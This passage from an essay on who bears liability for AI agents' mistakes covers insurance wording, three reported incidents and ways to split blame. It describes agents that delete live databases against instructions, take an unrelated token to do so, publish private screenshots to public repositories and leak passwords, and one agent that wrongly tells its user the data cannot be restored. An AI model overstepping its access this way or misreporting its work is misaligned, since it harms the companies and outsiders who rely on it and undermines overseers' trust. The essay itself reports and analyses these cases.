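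Even before AI agents, theft insurance could pay much less when employees were tricked into approving a transfer. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance* (2021), a manufacturer had paid more than $1 million to a thief who sent new bank details in a supplier's name. The manufacturer's policy covered up to $1 million for transfers made without its knowledge or consent, but only $100,000 for transfers that resulted from deception. A US appeals court allowed only the smaller sum because employees had approved the payments.

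An agent makes the outcome of such disputes harder to predict. If a policy covers deception only when a thief deceives an employee, the insurer may object that this thief deceived a program. The company could answer that, if so, nobody knew about the transfer and the larger cover applies, but Maya's approval of the plan and her colleague's release of the batch would weaken that argument. The company should ask its insurer in advance whether "employee" includes software acting for an employee. The answer may not matter for a €4,800 loss, since many policies make the customer pay the first several thousand euros.

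Some insurers exclude AI outright. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and damaged property, so the exclusions matter more for an agent that controls machinery than for one that pays invoices. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers in Germany, warns that the new product liability law there may leave gaps in existing business policies. The warning is reasonable for any company that offers its own agent to customers, although brokers earn money from selling cover.

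### Three incidents with real access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. After about nine days, the agent deleted a database of business contacts, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it.

Replit accepted responsibility. In a post that NDTV reproduced, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones. Replit had built the agent, hosted the database and given the agent access to it, so there was hardly anyone else to blame. However, the refund cost Replit little, and Masad's post was a business decision that doesn't bind any court.

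The second incident involved more companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event a day later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

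According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. The token was for managing web domains, but Railway, which hosted the database, also accepted it for deleting live data and asked for no confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same place as the data.

Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points out that PocketOS had let the agent work on live systems. Both accounts can be right. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it, Railway gave the token more access than its purpose required, and the agent used it for something nobody had asked for. If any one of these had been different, the database would have survived.

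In the third incident nothing broke, but researchers at the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked coding agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach an image to a private proposal, so the agents created public repositories and linked to the pictures there. Some of the pictures showed customers' billing records. Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, reported that the organisations included Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI laboratory.

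In 93% of the cases the repository was under the personal username of an employee who had asked for a picture and had probably never decided to publish anything. Glow came closer to finding the cause by repeating the task in a laboratory and recording the agent's reasoning, in which the agent described creating a public repository so that reviewers could see the images.

Crane's agent also wrote a confession when he asked it to explain itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported a similar admission in November from a coding assistant. It had failed to find a configuration file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. Like a model's written reasoning, such a confession is at most a lead for an investigator. The people whose passwords leaked also can't claim anything from the agent that wrote it.

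### Who should answer

One possible rule makes whoever delegates a task responsible for everything the agent does with it. This rule is easy to apply and gives people a reason to check an agent's work. It is also close to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that the customer, not the tool's maker, entered Amazon's site. The screenshot leak is a strong argument against the rule. Unlike an ordinary tool, the agents chose how to show the pictures, and the developers had no reason to expect a public repository, so blaming them would not have prevented the next leak.

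The case for holding the deploying company responsible is stronger, at least when the agent harms outsiders. The company chose the agent and profits from it. It can also set limits and buy insurance, which Maya can't do for it. A harmed supplier or customer shouldn't have to work out which of five companies wrote the faulty part. But if the deploying company always bears the whole loss, vendors have little reason to correct faults that only they can fix. PocketOS, for example, couldn't change how Railway's tokens worked.

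The third position is that developers should share the loss according to how much control they had. An old test for carelessness, which the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, helps to make this precise. Somebody is careless if they leave out a precaution whose cost *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a check on bank accounts would cost Maya's company €2,000 to build, and without it two forged invoices of €4,800 are likely to get through each year. The expected loss is €9,600 a year, so the company was careless not to build the check. But if the vendor could build it once for €20,000 and supply it to 500 customers, it would cost €40 per customer. The vendor could then prevent the harm most cheaply, so economists of law would usually make the vendor bear the loss. For a fault in the payment limit, they would usually place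 the loss on the company, because only the company knows how large its ordinary invoices are.

Control is harder to measure in practice than in this example. In the PocketOS case, it was spread over at least four companies, and each could blame another's mistake. In comments beneath McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what providers do to help their users' agents, and warns of inconsistent rulings and high defence costs. The deploying company should compensate outsiders in full before that dispute is settled, then recover a share from its vendors according to how much control each had. Employees should be held responsible for knowingly breaking rules, but not for risks the company accepted on their behalf.

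Inside the company, the owner named in the register has to answer for the agent. The best objection is that the owner may be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame and protects its designers.

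Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 2,132 office workers in Australia and New Zealand and found that 59% of non-managers were concerned about a lack of accountability for AI's mistakes, compared with 29% of managers (Salivio, 2026, *Accountability top concern in AI agent workplace use*). The figures don't show whether non-managers feared being blamed or feared that nobody would be, but managers have more say over how the company uses agents.

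The objection is a reason to give owners more power, since an agent without an owner is worse. The head of accounts payable needs the authority to refuse a new version of the agent, lower its limit and have it stopped. The owner also needs money for tests and enough time to oversee the agent, and someone who owns two hundred agents doesn't have that time. A company can check whether an owner has real power by asking what would have happened in October if the owner had requested the €2,000 check on bank accounts. If finance IT would have built it, it is fair to hold the owner responsible for not asking. If the owner did ask and the finance director refused to pay, the director should be responsible for the €4,800, and the company should have a record of the refusal.
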